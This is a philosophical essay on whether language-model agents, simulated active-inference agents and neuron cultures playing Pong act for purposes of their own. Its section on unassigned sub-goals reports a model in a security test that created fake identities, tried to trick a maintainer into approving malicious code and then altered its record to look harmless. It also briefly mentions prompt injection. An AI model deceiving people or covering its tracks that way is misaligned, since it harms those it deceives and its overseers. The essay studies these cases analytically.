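A high score on an unfamiliar game is evidence of a consequence model because a player without one usually wastes actions. The designers rejected levels that random play would solve more often than once in 10,000 attempts. A system that had to try every option in every new situation would need many moves to finish, if it finished at all, and the squared formula would give it a score near zero. It's hard to see how a player could finish a game with unfamiliar controls in fewer moves than most people without predicting what some of those moves would do.

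But a player can win without understanding the game. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100 per cent on the 25 public games by replaying the moves of human players. Like the robot with a list of answers about its door, the program makes excellent moves without predicting their results. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) claims that unintelligent strategies, such as repeating one action often enough, can get through every public game. The official scores come from other games that the developers have not seen, so a program can't replay recorded moves and a lucky trick is less likely to work.

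A language model may win a game legitimately while relying on a false theory of how the game works. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while describing a click in its reasoning as teleporting its character. The click actually did something else, but the level could be completed despite the mistake. On the second level the false theory failed, and Opus 4.7 kept following it. Opus 4.7 did have a model of consequences, since its predictions guided its clicks and could be wrong, but winning the first level was not evidence that this model of consequences was accurate.

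Training on similar games is harder to rule out. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common rules before making a move, but it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on the genre, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

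Training on similar games would weaken the claim that a model discovered the rules for itself. The model could still predict what its moves will do, as someone who learned chess as a child can. But it could instead have learned from thousands of those games which move tends to work in a given kind of picture, as a model-free learner does. The score alone doesn't show whether the model predicts the results of its moves.

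The harness can also supply part of the understanding. On one version of a game, Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1 per cent with a harness that researchers had built while studying other games from the public set. On another game, it scored zero even with that harness. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, similarly could not tell which parts of his own agent mattered. The agent wrote a working program to simulate each game, periodically simplified the program and checked it by replaying past observations. To separate the effects of these parts, he built four versions that add them in stages.

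An experimenter could test directly whether predictions guide an agent's moves by changing the predictions. In the maze game, the experimenter could secretly edit Astra's program so that it predicted a patrol would turn left where the patrol actually turns right. If the agent then walked into the patrol, and avoided it again after correcting the program, the prediction would have been guiding its moves. If the agent took the same safe route despite the edit, it would be relying on something else.

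## Whether language models act for purposes of their own

If the maze experiment shows that predictions guide the agent, then the agent has the required consequence model. But a consequence model isn't sufficient for action, and one might still doubt that the agent is trying to get through the maze. ARC Prize designed the maze, and OpenAI trained the network. Perhaps getting through is the purpose of the people who set the agent to play, just as hitting the target is the purpose of whoever fires a guided missile.

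### The enactive verdict

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) makes the most detailed case for this doubt. It takes the three conditions in the enactive definition of agency, which Barandiaran helped to write, and applies them to language models one at a time.

A language model fails the condition of individuality because people produce and maintain it, and its own activity does nothing to sustain it. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say which thing the agent would be. It could be the text passing through the network, the network, which blindly transforms whatever text it receives, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program is running.

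This second difficulty is less serious if the language-model agent is the whole system of network, harness and files. The files record what the agent has done and affect what it does next. But the files don't decay when the agent fails at its task, and anyone can copy them, so the agent still isn't an individual in the enactive sense.

A language model fails the condition of normativity because performing badly does not threaten its existence, and because its developers chose the loss that training reduces. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can usually find its mistakes when someone asks it to, but never notices them otherwise. That evidence is out of date, since GPT-6 Astra checked its own predictions in the maze game. However, the people who made the game set the standard of success, so the main objection stands.

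The third condition, interactional asymmetry, is partly met. A chat model waits for a prompt, and its output then follows from that input. But its own words are fed back as input, so they influence what it produces next. Memory, planning, self-checking and tools make the system more of a source of what happens.

Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs he has left himself. The comparison also supports the view that language models can have purposes of their own, because the man plainly acts, even though he learns what he is trying to do by reading his notes. If language models lack purposes, the reason can't simply be that their memory is stored outside the network.

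Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, reach the same verdict about newer services that manage calendars or prepare presentations. They contrast a chatbot with a friend who hears about the same problem for the eleventh time. The friend may get tired, worry that the brooding is unhealthy, or disagree and look for a kind way to say so. The chatbot can keep the same tone throughout, and someone can configure it to agree with everything.

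Whether a language model acts for purposes of its own depends on who maintains the system and where its standards come from, so greater ability alone would not change the verdict. A language-model agent could outperform every human at every task and still fail to meet the first two conditions.

### Purpose-structured and purposeful

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models produce text that seems purposeful without having purposes of their own. They call the models *purpose-structured* because people wrote the training text with purposes in mind and the models reproduce its patterns, and *purpose-bounded* because further training keeps the output within limits that people recognise as sensible. They deny that the models are *purposeful*, which would require a purpose to be present throughout their behaviour and some concern for whether the goal is achieved.

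A language model's letter of complaint might describe the fault, mention the receipt and ask for a refund because people who want refunds write that way. A customer who wrote the same letter would care whether the money came, and would write again if it didn't.

An agent with access to email can also write again. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the second letter is purpose-structured too, since people who want refunds send reminders. This works well for a text predictor that is continuing a familiar kind of correspondence. It works less well for an agent in an unfamiliar game, where no existing text describes what the controls do. If the agent chooses a move because it predicts that the move will open a door, its behaviour depends on what the move would bring about, as premise 2 of the main argument requires. What remains of the distinction is the idea of concern. (Whether concern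 has to be felt is a question for a later section.)

Barandiaran and Almendros concede that language models would count as agents under *representational functionalism*, a philosophy of mind that defines mental states by what they do in a system that represents the world and draws inferences. For example, someone reads that it will rain, knows that umbrellas keep off rain, and takes one. A language model can make the same inference. It has no hands, but it can tell someone else to take the umbrella.

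They reject this kind of view as too liberal, because a machine's output is not automatically an action. They point to the difference between reaching for a bicycle and being blown towards it. But a functionalist can explain that difference, since reaching depends on a representation of where the hand will end up and being blown towards the bicycle doesn't. Their objection is more effective against views that require no goals at all.

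### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes systems such as ChatGPT as "agency without intelligence". *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, explains that they act effectively and solve problems without understanding or intention. According to *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), Floridi now treats artificial agency as a type distinct from both the purposefulness of living things and human intentionality. He therefore isn't claiming that language models have purposes as animals do.

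In 2004, Floridi and Sanders gave three criteria for an artificial agent: it interacts with its environment, works without direct outside control, and adapts from experience. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out that these criteria leave out goals, and adds normativity as a fourth. Without it, a thermostat that learned when a family gets up and warmed the house in time would seem to be an agent. Wong (2025) objects that Floridi and many others assume that artificial systems can act, without asking how this is possible.

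Barandiaran and Almendros reverse Floridi's phrase "agency without intelligence" and call language models collective intelligence without agency, because the models' abilities come from the many people whose writing they were trained on. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Floridi's definition of agency doesn't require a purpose and theirs does. A language model could therefore have agency in Floridi's sense but not in theirs.

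Other writers treat agency as a matter of degree. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes several such accounts. Dung, for example, assesses a system's goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Fourie instead classifies agency by type, as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. A company is a conventional example of collective, legal, non-human agency. An AI system that was itself liable for its actions would be an individual, legal, non-human agent, which Fourie classes as controversial.

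Legal agency in this sense is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by what one does, intentionally or not. A court could therefore treat a program as a legal agent without deciding whether it had any purposes.

### A threshold that language models might cross

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) give purposes more weight in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. They wanted a threshold that separates agents from everything else without requiring life or consciousness. On their account, some things are *up to* an agent, as a cat can decide whether to scratch the sofa but not whether to shed hair. What an agent does depends on its environment, its repertoire of possible actions, and its history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its actions then change all three.

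They say that every autonomous system begins with goals that a programmer or, metaphorically, nature has set, but only agents develop new goals while pursuing the original ones. A capuchin monkey that wants food, for example, learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and may then start trying to crack open whatever it finds.

"Artificial Agency and Large Language Models" considers two systems from 2023 and concludes that language models are not agents yet. Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to plan and run chemistry experiments, could search the web, read documentation, run code and control laboratory equipment. But it started afresh after each experiment, so it built up no history. The second system was a simulated town in which a language model controlled each inhabitant and the inhabitants kept a record of their experiences. The experimenters prompted one inhabitant to organise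 a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. These characters had histories and formed new plans, but only inside a simulation.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought that a system combining the two designs could be an agent, and expected one soon. It would need to keep its history and be able to extend its repertoire. By 2026, Astra was keeping notes and writing its own programs during a game. Their answer of "not yet" may therefore no longer hold for agents that carry such notes and programs from one task to the next and form new goals as a result.

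Their threshold also excludes single-celled organisms, whose responses seem to depend on the kind of organism rather than on what the individual has learned. Enactivists hold almost the opposite view, counting the bacterium as an agent but not the language model. The two sides can agree on the facts about both systems and still disagree about whether having a purpose of one's own depends on needing something or on having learned to want it.

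### Goals that come from outside

The argument from externally given goals holds that a language-model agent has no purposes of its own, because people supply all of its goals, either in training or in a prompt, and a goal supplied from outside is not the system's own. The argument depends mostly on this last premise, which looks much less secure when applied to other sources of goals.

| Source of the goal | Example | What keeps the goal in force | What failure costs the system |
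| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolution | A rat looks for sugar | Its appetite and need for energy | Hunger, and eventually death |
| Upbringing | A woman practises the piano her parents made her learn | Her habits and interests | Disappointment and a fading skill |
| Employer | A courier delivers a parcel | Her wish to keep her job | Perhaps her wages |
| Prompt | An agent books a train ticket | The text it receives and its training to act on such text | Apparently nothing |

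The rat likes sugar because natural selection favored ancestors that did, not because it chose to. Enactivists would say that the rat's need for energy is still its own, because its own metabolism creates the need. If so, where a goal came from doesn't determine whether it is the system's own. If chemists assembled a living cell that fed on plastic, the cell would need plastic as much as *E. coli* needs sugar, even though the chemists had chosen its diet. Enactivists therefore don't need the premise that a goal from outside can't be the system's own. Their real objection is that a language model doesn't depend on achieving its goals.

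The same comparison weakens the objection that a loss function is external to the model. Reproductive success is external to the rat too, since the rat has no interest in how many descendants it leaves, yet selection for it produced an animal with appetites. Training might likewise produce a network with goals that nobody wrote into the loss function. Finding out would require studying the trained network, not just the loss function.

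**Upbringing.** At eight, the woman practised because her parents made her. At thirty she lives alone and has chosen a flat where the neighbours don't mind the noise. The goal has become hers because it now affects her other choices. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that agents with their own norms can make outside norms their own in this way.

The nearest equivalent for a language model may be *constitutional AI*, a training method that Barandiaran and Almendros describe. Developers write a set of principles, and the model criticises and rewrites its own replies to fit them. The developers train the model on the rewritten replies, then use a second model's judgements to reward replies that follow the principles. If the training works, the model follows the principles without being reminded, much as a child learns to follow a rule when no adult is watching. But for an enactivist, the child's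 rule becomes part of a self that she has to maintain, and the model has no such self.

People can act for an end that isn't their own in any deeper sense. A courier may care whether a parcel arrives only because she wants to be paid, but she still drives to the address the dispatcher chose in order to deliver it. Similarly, a conscript who would rather be at home still digs in order to make a trench.

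Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that language models also differ from people in that they make no commitments. The courier has agreed to deliver the parcel, and others can hold her to it. On Fenoglio's view, users who regard a language model as an agent are projecting onto it a standing that only people have. Greater ability can't give it that standing, because a commitment is a position in a social practice and not a skill. This is a plausible account of promising, but purposive behaviour in general doesn't require commitments. A rat has made none, and the devaluation experiments are good evidence that it presses the lever to get pellets.

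Suppose a user prompts an agent to book the cheapest train to Leeds. It compares fares, rejects a ticket that would miss a connection, and tries another website when the first one fails. If these choices depend on its predictions, the agent is acting for an end at least as much as the conscript is. Unlike the courier, it gets no wages, and it receives no reward after training. But not every goal has to serve a further one, as the rat shows when it eats sugar without doing so to get something else.

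The premise about outside goals therefore fails as a general rule. A weaker claim, that the agent has little control over its goals, is more plausible. The woman could give up the piano and the courier could resign, whereas another prompt may be enough to make the agent pursue the opposite goal. This is a reason to deny that the agent is autonomous, but not that it acts, since premise 1 requires only that behaviour be for an end, wherever the end came from.

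### Stability and distraction

A goal might become the system's own if it lasts. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) argues against treating these systems as normal agents because too little about them lasts. The network keeps no record from one call to the next. Its output is partly random, small changes in the wording of its input can alter that output greatly, and everything it learns about the world reaches it as tokens. Perrier and Bennett argue that an agent must be identifiable, continue over time, persist from one session to another and be reasonably consistent, and that these features of the network undermine all four requirements. They think notes and tools reduce the problem but cannot solve it.

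Perrier and Bennett's paper argues from the design of these systems and reports no measurements of its own. Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol supports them in one respect, because the model did much worse when the harness discarded its earlier reasoning. But the experiment also shows that changing the harness can restore a good deal of continuity. Their claim that one contradictory token can make a whole plan collapse is hard to reconcile with Astra's later results, since a player whose plans often collapsed would be unlikely to finish most levels in fewer moves than the median human.

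Dispositions from training may last longer than goals from a prompt. Betley and colleagues trained models to choose risky gambles, and the preference also appeared in how the models described themselves.

Perrier and Bennett raise a harder problem, which is whose goal it would be. Two agents can run on the same network with different memories. One might be trying to sell a house for the highest price possible while the other tries to buy it for the lowest. The network can't sensibly have both purposes, so each purpose, if there is one, must belong to a particular running agent with its own prompt and notes.

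Keeping a goal for a long time is neither sufficient nor necessary for having a purpose. A thermostat may keep the same setting for twenty years without having a purpose of its own, and a toddler who wants a ball and forgets it a minute later did want it.

Resistance to distraction is a better sign, because a system that is pursuing something should return to it after an interruption. If a stranger handed the courier a note telling her to leave the parcel in a hedge, she would probably ignore it. Language-model agents are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. An agent that obeys them has dropped its user's goal merely because it read other text. Perrier and Bennett cite such attacks as evidence of instability, though they rely on studies of models from 2024 or earlier.

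Language models resist some pressure. Cuffari and colleagues mention that models will argue with a user who believes that the earth is flat, but this may show only that the training text overwhelmingly favours a round earth. Resistance would be evidence of a purpose only if it protected something the agent was trying to achieve, for example if the agent refused an instruction because following it would make the agent miss its train.

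### Sub-goals that nobody assigned

Fourie relays a case from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. During a cyber-security test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 researched a piece of software's maintainers, created several fake identities and tried to trick one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. METR, another organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had together pursued a goal that nobody had given them.

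Fourie treats the first case as anecdotal evidence of *instrumental goals*, which nobody programs into a system but which help it reach the goals it has. The case is evidence that the model reasons about means and ends, which makes the missile comparison look poor, but it is weaker evidence that the model has a purpose of its own. A courier whose van breaks down may decide to borrow a bicycle. Nobody assigned her that goal, but she wants the bicycle only for the delivery. The fake identities seem to have served the assigned task in the same way.

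*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026), a theoretical article, goes further and claims that agentic systems can represent, evaluate and revise their own goals. Whether those goals are really the system's own depends largely on the standard it uses to evaluate them. An agent that drops one sub-goal because another would serve the prompt better is still judging its goals by the prompt. People also judge their goals by other goals, but theirs come from many sources and have to fit into one life. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that agency requires some unity of this kind as well as the pursuit of goals. An agent that weighed its prompt against lasting aims from its training, and adjusted each to the others, would come closer to this than one that followed whatever instruction it read last.

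An experimenter could adapt the devaluation test to check whether an agent has a purpose that its prompt doesn't explain. Suppose an agent starts collecting passwords because they help with an assigned task, and the experimenter then cancels the task. If the agent understands this and stops, the passwords were only a means. If it continues, it may be acting from habit, like an overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever after the food has lost its value. The experimenter would therefore also have to block the agent's usual method. If the agent then found a new way to get passwords, though no remaining task required them, it would have a goal that the prompt no longer explained.

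## Simulated active-inference agents and neurons in a dish

A simulated active-inference agent has a consequence model because its programmers wrote one into the code, so no devaluation test is needed to detect it. According to Da Costa and colleagues, predictions and preferences completely describe such an agent. Anyone can change a prediction in the program and watch the agent choose differently. These agents therefore meet the requirement more plainly than any animal does, and the remaining doubt is whether a simulation can act at all.

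The best-known simulations of this kind imitate an experiment on living neurons. If those neurons had a consequence model, nobody could look it up.

### Pong in a dish

For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew layers of brain cells on chips covered with electrodes. Some of the cells came from the cortex of mouse embryos and others from human stem cells, and each chip held roughly a million. The electrodes could stimulate the cells and record their firing, so a computer could connect each culture to a game of Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a bouncing ball.

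Eight electrodes signalled where the ball was. The active electrode indicated the ball's position along the paddle's line of movement, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, indicated its distance from the paddle. Firing in one region of the chip moved the paddle up, and in another moved it down. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same burst for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball then set off in a random direction.

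The idea came from active inference. Nobody knows what a dish of neurons would find rewarding, but the theory implies that a network will learn to avoid whatever makes its input unpredictable. If the theory is right, cultures that receive unpredictable input when they miss the ball should learn to hit it.

Kagan and colleagues ran 399 sessions and compared the first five minutes of play with the following fifteen. They used three main controls: chips with nutrient fluid but no cells, living cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the game, and a program that moved the paddle at random. Only the cultures that received information improved, and in the later period their average rallies were longer than those of every control group. The random program moved its paddle more than any of the others without playing better, so more movement alone probably doesn't explain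 the improvement.

The human cells improved more than the mouse cells. The t statistic, which divides an average improvement by its uncertainty, was 10.44 for the human cells and 6.15 for the mouse cells. If each session supplied one early and one late score, the human cells improved by about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. But the 138 human-cell sessions came from only 11 cultures. The reported p-value, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, is far too small for a test on 11 independent results, so the analysis must have counted sessions separately. Sessions with the same culture probably resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The mouse cultures missed the opening ball about as often as the empty chips did.

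A second experiment varied what happened after a miss. Some cultures received the unpredictable stimulation, others received silence before the ball restarted, and for a third group the ball bounced and carried on. Only the first group improved significantly over a session, though the second still played better than the third. Information about the ball was therefore not enough for learning, and misses also had to change the culture's input. The learning didn't seem to carry over from one session to the next.

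### Pong, a maze and the Tower of Hanoi in simulation

Friston and colleagues then built an agent that learned a similar game by planning. Its world was a box five squares by six, and it received an on-or-off signal from each of the 30 squares. Its programmers gave it a cycle of 40 hidden states and three paddle movements, but it had to learn what it would observe in each state. Whenever it missed the ball, all 30 signals became random.

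The agent missed every ball for the first 150 steps. By then it was learning that some states, which were the ones in which it missed, led to unpredictable signals. Their ambiguity raised the expected free energy of any movement that led to them, so the agent began to move the paddle under the ball. It hit the ball only to keep the signals predictable and had no preference for hitting it otherwise.

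Friston and colleagues compared this agent with one that also had *intended* states, which were goals it worked backwards from to rule out dead ends. They tested both on a harder version of Pong, with a wider and shallower box, and then on two other tasks.

| Task | Without intended states | With intended states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier Pong | Rallies of up to 7 hits | No trial |
| Harder Pong | Rallies of up to 4 hits | Rallies of 4 to 6 after about a minute, fluent play after three |
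| Maze | Explored every location, with no target to reach | Reached a distant target |
| Tower of Hanoi, 100 problems | Failed when the solution took five moves or more | Solved every problem |

In the maze, the agent could sense only whether its square was white or black, and it treated black squares as something like an electric shock. After exploring, it received a target. With a mild aversion to black squares, it crossed one of them, and with a strong aversion, it took a route of about 20 steps that avoided them all. Its knowledge of the maze was the same both times, so its route changed because it combined that knowledge with a different preference, much as a rat does when it passes a devaluation test.

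In this version of the Tower of Hanoi, the agents had to rearrange four coloured balls on three pillars to match a pattern. Both agents looked only one move ahead. The one without intended states preferred arrangements that resembled the target, which was enough for short problems. It presumably failed on longer ones because their solutions begin with moves that make the arrangement look less like the target. The other agent solved this by working backwards from the target.

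The weaker agent still had a consequence model, but its predictions didn't reach far enough.

### Whether the cultures predicted the results of their firing

Friston and colleagues suggest that the living cultures were planning in the same limited way as their simpler agent, because both produced short rallies and neither became fluent. But this inference fails for the same reason it did for the simulated bacterium.

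Kagan and colleagues themselves mention a mechanism that needs no predictions. The regular burst after a hit may stabilise the connections between neurons, while the random stimulation after a miss disrupts them. Suppose a culture has two possible patterns of connections, returning 60 per cent of balls with one and 30 per cent with the other, and each miss makes it switch to one of them at random, possibly the same one. On average it keeps the better pattern for 2.5 balls and the worse one for 1.4. It therefore uses the better pattern for about 64 per cent of balls and returns 49 per cent overall, compared with 45 per cent if it picked a pattern at random for every ball. The culture would seem to be avoiding the random stimulation, even though nothing in it represented that stimulation in advance.

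Friston and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can't explain the cultures' behaviour because nobody could have rewarded them. But a model-free learner only needs something that strengthens some responses and weakens others, and the stimulation after hits and misses may have done that. Their argument shows that nobody knew in advance what would work as a reward for neurons, but this doesn't mean that the neurons planned.

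A video from the 2022 experiment is more suggestive. After a hit, the paddle often moved towards the ball's return point before the ball reached the far wall. This looks like anticipation, but it could be a learned response to the ball's direction. Even if the culture predicted the ball's path, a consequence model would also have to represent what moving the paddle would change.

The follow-up study *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares the mouse and human cultures with deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial neural network learns from rewards. Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves for a given amount of experience. Planners often have high sample efficiency, but a model-free learner can too if it changes its stored values by a larger fraction after each result. High sample efficiency alone therefore would not show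 whether the cultures use a model of the consequences of their actions.

An experimenter could instead adapt the devaluation test. During training, the ball would always restart the same way, so that the noise was the only unpredictable result of a miss. With the game paused, half of the cultures would then receive one recording of noise repeatedly until it became predictable, while the other half received fresh noise each time. Finally, both groups would play with no stimulation after hits or misses. If a culture had learned that missing brings noise and was avoiding the noise because it was unpredictable, the repeated recording should lead it to miss more often. A culture whose connections had merely settled into a useful pattern would play as before. The test would have to fit into one session, because the cultures seem to lose what they learn quickly.

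Kagan and colleagues call their results supportive but not conclusive, which is fair. The experiment is good evidence that neurons in a dish can learn from what follows their firing, but weak evidence that they predict it.

### The dispute over "sentient"

The title of the 2022 paper says that the neurons "exhibit sentience", and many neuroscientists objected. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), Balci, Ben Hamed and 28 colleagues challenged the claim that a single layer of cortical neurons had displayed intelligent and sentient behaviour. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones had already described the behaviour to the Science Media Centre as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

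Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant the word in a technical and deflationary sense, like "surprise" and "belief" in active inference. They also pointed out that the published paper had defined the term, and they proposed that future papers include glossaries.

The 2022 paper defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. *E. coli*, with its chemical memory for sugar, seems to meet that definition. In 2023, Friston and colleagues called the cultures sentient in a more demanding sense, which requires a model of the consequences of action. The Pong results support the 2022 claim much better than the 2023 one.

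### Whether a simulated agent acts

The programmed agent has the model of consequences that the cultures may lack, but it is a simulation, and simulating something doesn't reproduce its physical effects. *From Maps to Metabolism* explains this with the example of a storm, which consists of pressure gradients, convection and moving moisture, whereas a simulation of one consists of voltages in silicon that represent a storm. Making the simulation more detailed wouldn't bring it any closer to producing rain. *Consciousness*, which defends a theory that ties experience to a system's physical causal powers, similarly points out that simulating a star doesn't bend space-time around the computer.

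Both works use the argument against conscious computers, but it extends easily to action. An act changes something, and a simulated act changes only a simulated world, so it is not an act, just as a simulated storm is not a storm.

This argument fits calculation badly. Suppose a program simulates an old mechanical adding machine, wheel by wheel, and someone uses it to add 17 and 25. The simulated wheels have no weight, but 42 is the actual sum, and a shopkeeper could put it in her accounts. Similarly, a program that simulates a grandmaster's chess play makes real moves, and an opponent it checkmates has lost. Adding and chess depend on how one state leads to another under certain rules, and a simulation can preserve that.

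Pong belongs with chess here because it has always been a computer game, with no physical original for Friston's agent to simulate. When the agent returns the ball, it really does return it, in the only sense possible in Pong. Its solution to the Tower of Hanoi would also work for anyone with four balls and three pillars. The maze is closer to the simulated storm, since the agent doesn't physically move and the black squares deliver no real shocks.

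An engineer could also connect the Pong program to a camera and a motor, so that it moved a wooden paddle in front of a rubber ball. The program could still choose its movements by the same calculation. If the robot acts when it returns the ball, then being a program can't be what prevented the simulated agent from acting, though having no physical objects to act on might have. The living cultures had no physical paddle either, so anyone who rejects the simulated agent for that reason has to reject the neurons too.

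*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that a simulation doesn't automatically have the properties of what it simulates, and that copying outward behaviour may not be enough. But it argues that calling something a simulation doesn't settle the question, which depends on whether the physical machine has the relevant causal organisation, including how it would respond to interventions. The paper applies this test to consciousness, but it suits agency at least as well. A film of the Pong agent's best rally shows all the right moves, but it contains no predictions that someone could change to produce a different move. In the running program, changing a prediction can change the move, so the machine does select its outputs by their predicted consequences, even if other things about it are simulated.

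The argument that a simulated storm makes nothing wet is much stronger when applied to needs than to choices. A simulated bacterium that finds simulated sugar doesn't feed anything, and if its energy variable falls to zero, the computer keeps running. Needing sugar is like being wet, because simulating it doesn't produce it, whereas choosing a move is more like adding, because a simulated addition is still an addition.

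### Computing free energy and living by it

Wiese and Friston (2021) use the free energy principle to distinguish systems that simulate conscious beings from systems that are conscious themselves. Their distinction addresses the problem that, if an organism's physical processes amount to minimising free energy and a computer can carry out the same minimisation, the mathematics alone seems insufficient to tell the two apart.

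The philosopher Wanja Wiese has since suggested where living organisms and computer simulations of them differ. One difference is that minimising free energy helps an organism stay alive, because the processes involved keep it within the states it can survive. A computer can calculate the same quantities, but its memory chips last equally well whether the simulated organism lives or dies.

The other difference is in the path of causes. In an organism, internal states act directly on the states at its boundary, and those act on the outside. In an ordinary computer, the numbers for all these states sit in memory, and none of them changes another directly, because the processor has to read one and write the next. Nobody could therefore cut out the part of the computer that is the simulated brain and connect it to a body, as one could in principle with a brain made of silicon neurons. (One could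 copy the software into a robot, but that would leave the hardware behind.)

Wiese treats the causal path as the more promising condition for artificial consciousness, since requiring a system to sustain itself would need a stronger argument. For agency, self-sustenance seems to matter more than the causal path, because it gives a physical version of the enactive requirement that an agent have something at stake. If the robot with the wooden paddle had an ordinary processor, every belief would pass through the processor on the way to the motor, but the robot would still return the ball because of what it predicted. It is hard to see why the wiring between the prediction and the movement should decide whether the movement was an act.

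Even a living system's actions may not meet that demand. The neurons in the dish were living cells with their own metabolism, and they interacted directly with the electrodes. But the researchers supplied the nutrient fluid, and a culture that missed every ball got as much of it as one that played well.

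## Whether purposive behaviour needs experience

Nobody knows whether a culture of neurons in a dish feels anything when it misses the ball in Pong. If purposive behaviour needs *experience*, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system, we can't say the culture was trying to hit the ball until we know whether it has experience.

Experience is easy to confuse with caring how things turn out and with the *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of what one does. A football supporter watching a penalty has experiences and cares about the result, but she has no sense of agency over the kick because someone else is taking it. A man idly clicking a pen may have a sense of agency but not care whether the pen clicks.

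Experience, a sense of agency and caring might each be necessary for action, but for different reasons. Agents might need experience in order to know what they are doing. They might need a sense of agency because an act has to seem to the agent to be her own. They might need to care because a creature can't have an end that it is indifferent to.

### Anscombe on knowing what one is doing

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that anyone who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it, and knows this without observation, just as people can normally tell without looking whether their own knees are bent. A woman buttering toast, for example, doesn't find out what she is doing by watching her hands.

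Anscombe thought that an agent's knowledge of her own action helps to produce that action. She compared this knowledge to the shopping list of a man who is followed by a detective writing down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes "butter", that mistake is in the record.

This view can support an argument that action needs experience:

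1. Every action is intentional under some description.
2. Whoever does something intentionally knows, without observation, that she is doing it.
3. Such knowledge takes experience.
4. So every action takes experience.

Davidson accepted premise 1 but rejected premise 2. *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (Özaltun 2016) calls this the most influential criticism of Anscombe's thesis. Davidson's example is a man who presses hard as he writes on a page, to make ten carbon copies at once. He doesn't know whether the last sheet is legible. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on Anscombe's book, also argues that acting intentionally does not strictly require knowledge of one's act. Anscombe's defenders can answer that the man at least knows he is writing, which is enough for the argument because premise 1 requires only one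 description.

Premise 3 is harder to defend. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, distinguishes experience from *access consciousness*, which a mental state has if its content is available for reasoning, memory and other uses. The shopper's list works because its content guides his choices. He could know what he was doing in that sense whether or not the knowledge felt like anything. Anscombe's view therefore supports requiring a plan that guides the agent more than it supports requiring experience.

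### The sense of agency

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes the sense of agency from the facts about who did what. Someone who presses a lift button just as the doors close by themselves may feel that she closed them. People can also do something without feeling responsible for the result.

The standard explanation of the sense of agency is the *comparator model*. When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it sends a copy to an internal model, which predicts how the limb will move. The brain then compares the prediction with what the senses register. If they match, the person feels that the movement was hers. The internal model is a consequence model, so a creature without one could not get a sense of agency in this way, though it might still act.

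According to the encyclopedia, a perfect prediction leaves no difference between the predicted and actual result, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive feeling. People also seem to construct part of the feeling afterwards. In one type of experiment, participants watched a clock hand and pressed a key, which caused a tone a quarter of a second later. They judged the key press to be later, and the tone earlier, than when either occurred alone. If the key usually produced a tone, the judged time of the press shifted even on trials without one, so a prediction must have caused the shift. If tones were less likely, the shift occurred only when a tone sounded. A feeling constructed after an act can't be what made it an act.

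The two judged times also shifted less towards each other when someone coerced the participants. Yet people still act under coercion, as when a cashier hands over the money at gunpoint to stay alive.

A thirsty person with delusions of control who fills a glass and turns off the tap when it is full is plainly acting, even if it seems to her that somebody else is moving her arm. Anarchic hand syndrome is a less clear case. After damage to the medial frontal lobe, a patient's hand may respond to nearby objects while the patient experiences its movements as involuntary. These movements probably aren't the patient's actions, but Frankfurt's account explains why without mentioning feelings. A mechanism inside the patient guides the hand, and the patient doesn't. The lack of a sense of agency may just be a sign of this.

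### Whether an end has to matter to someone

An enactivist can argue that purposive behaviour requires experience. On this view, behaviour is for an end only if the end matters to the system, and an end matters to a system only if the system feels some concern about it. Weber and Varela came close to this argument when they traced our understanding of purpose to our own desires and efforts.

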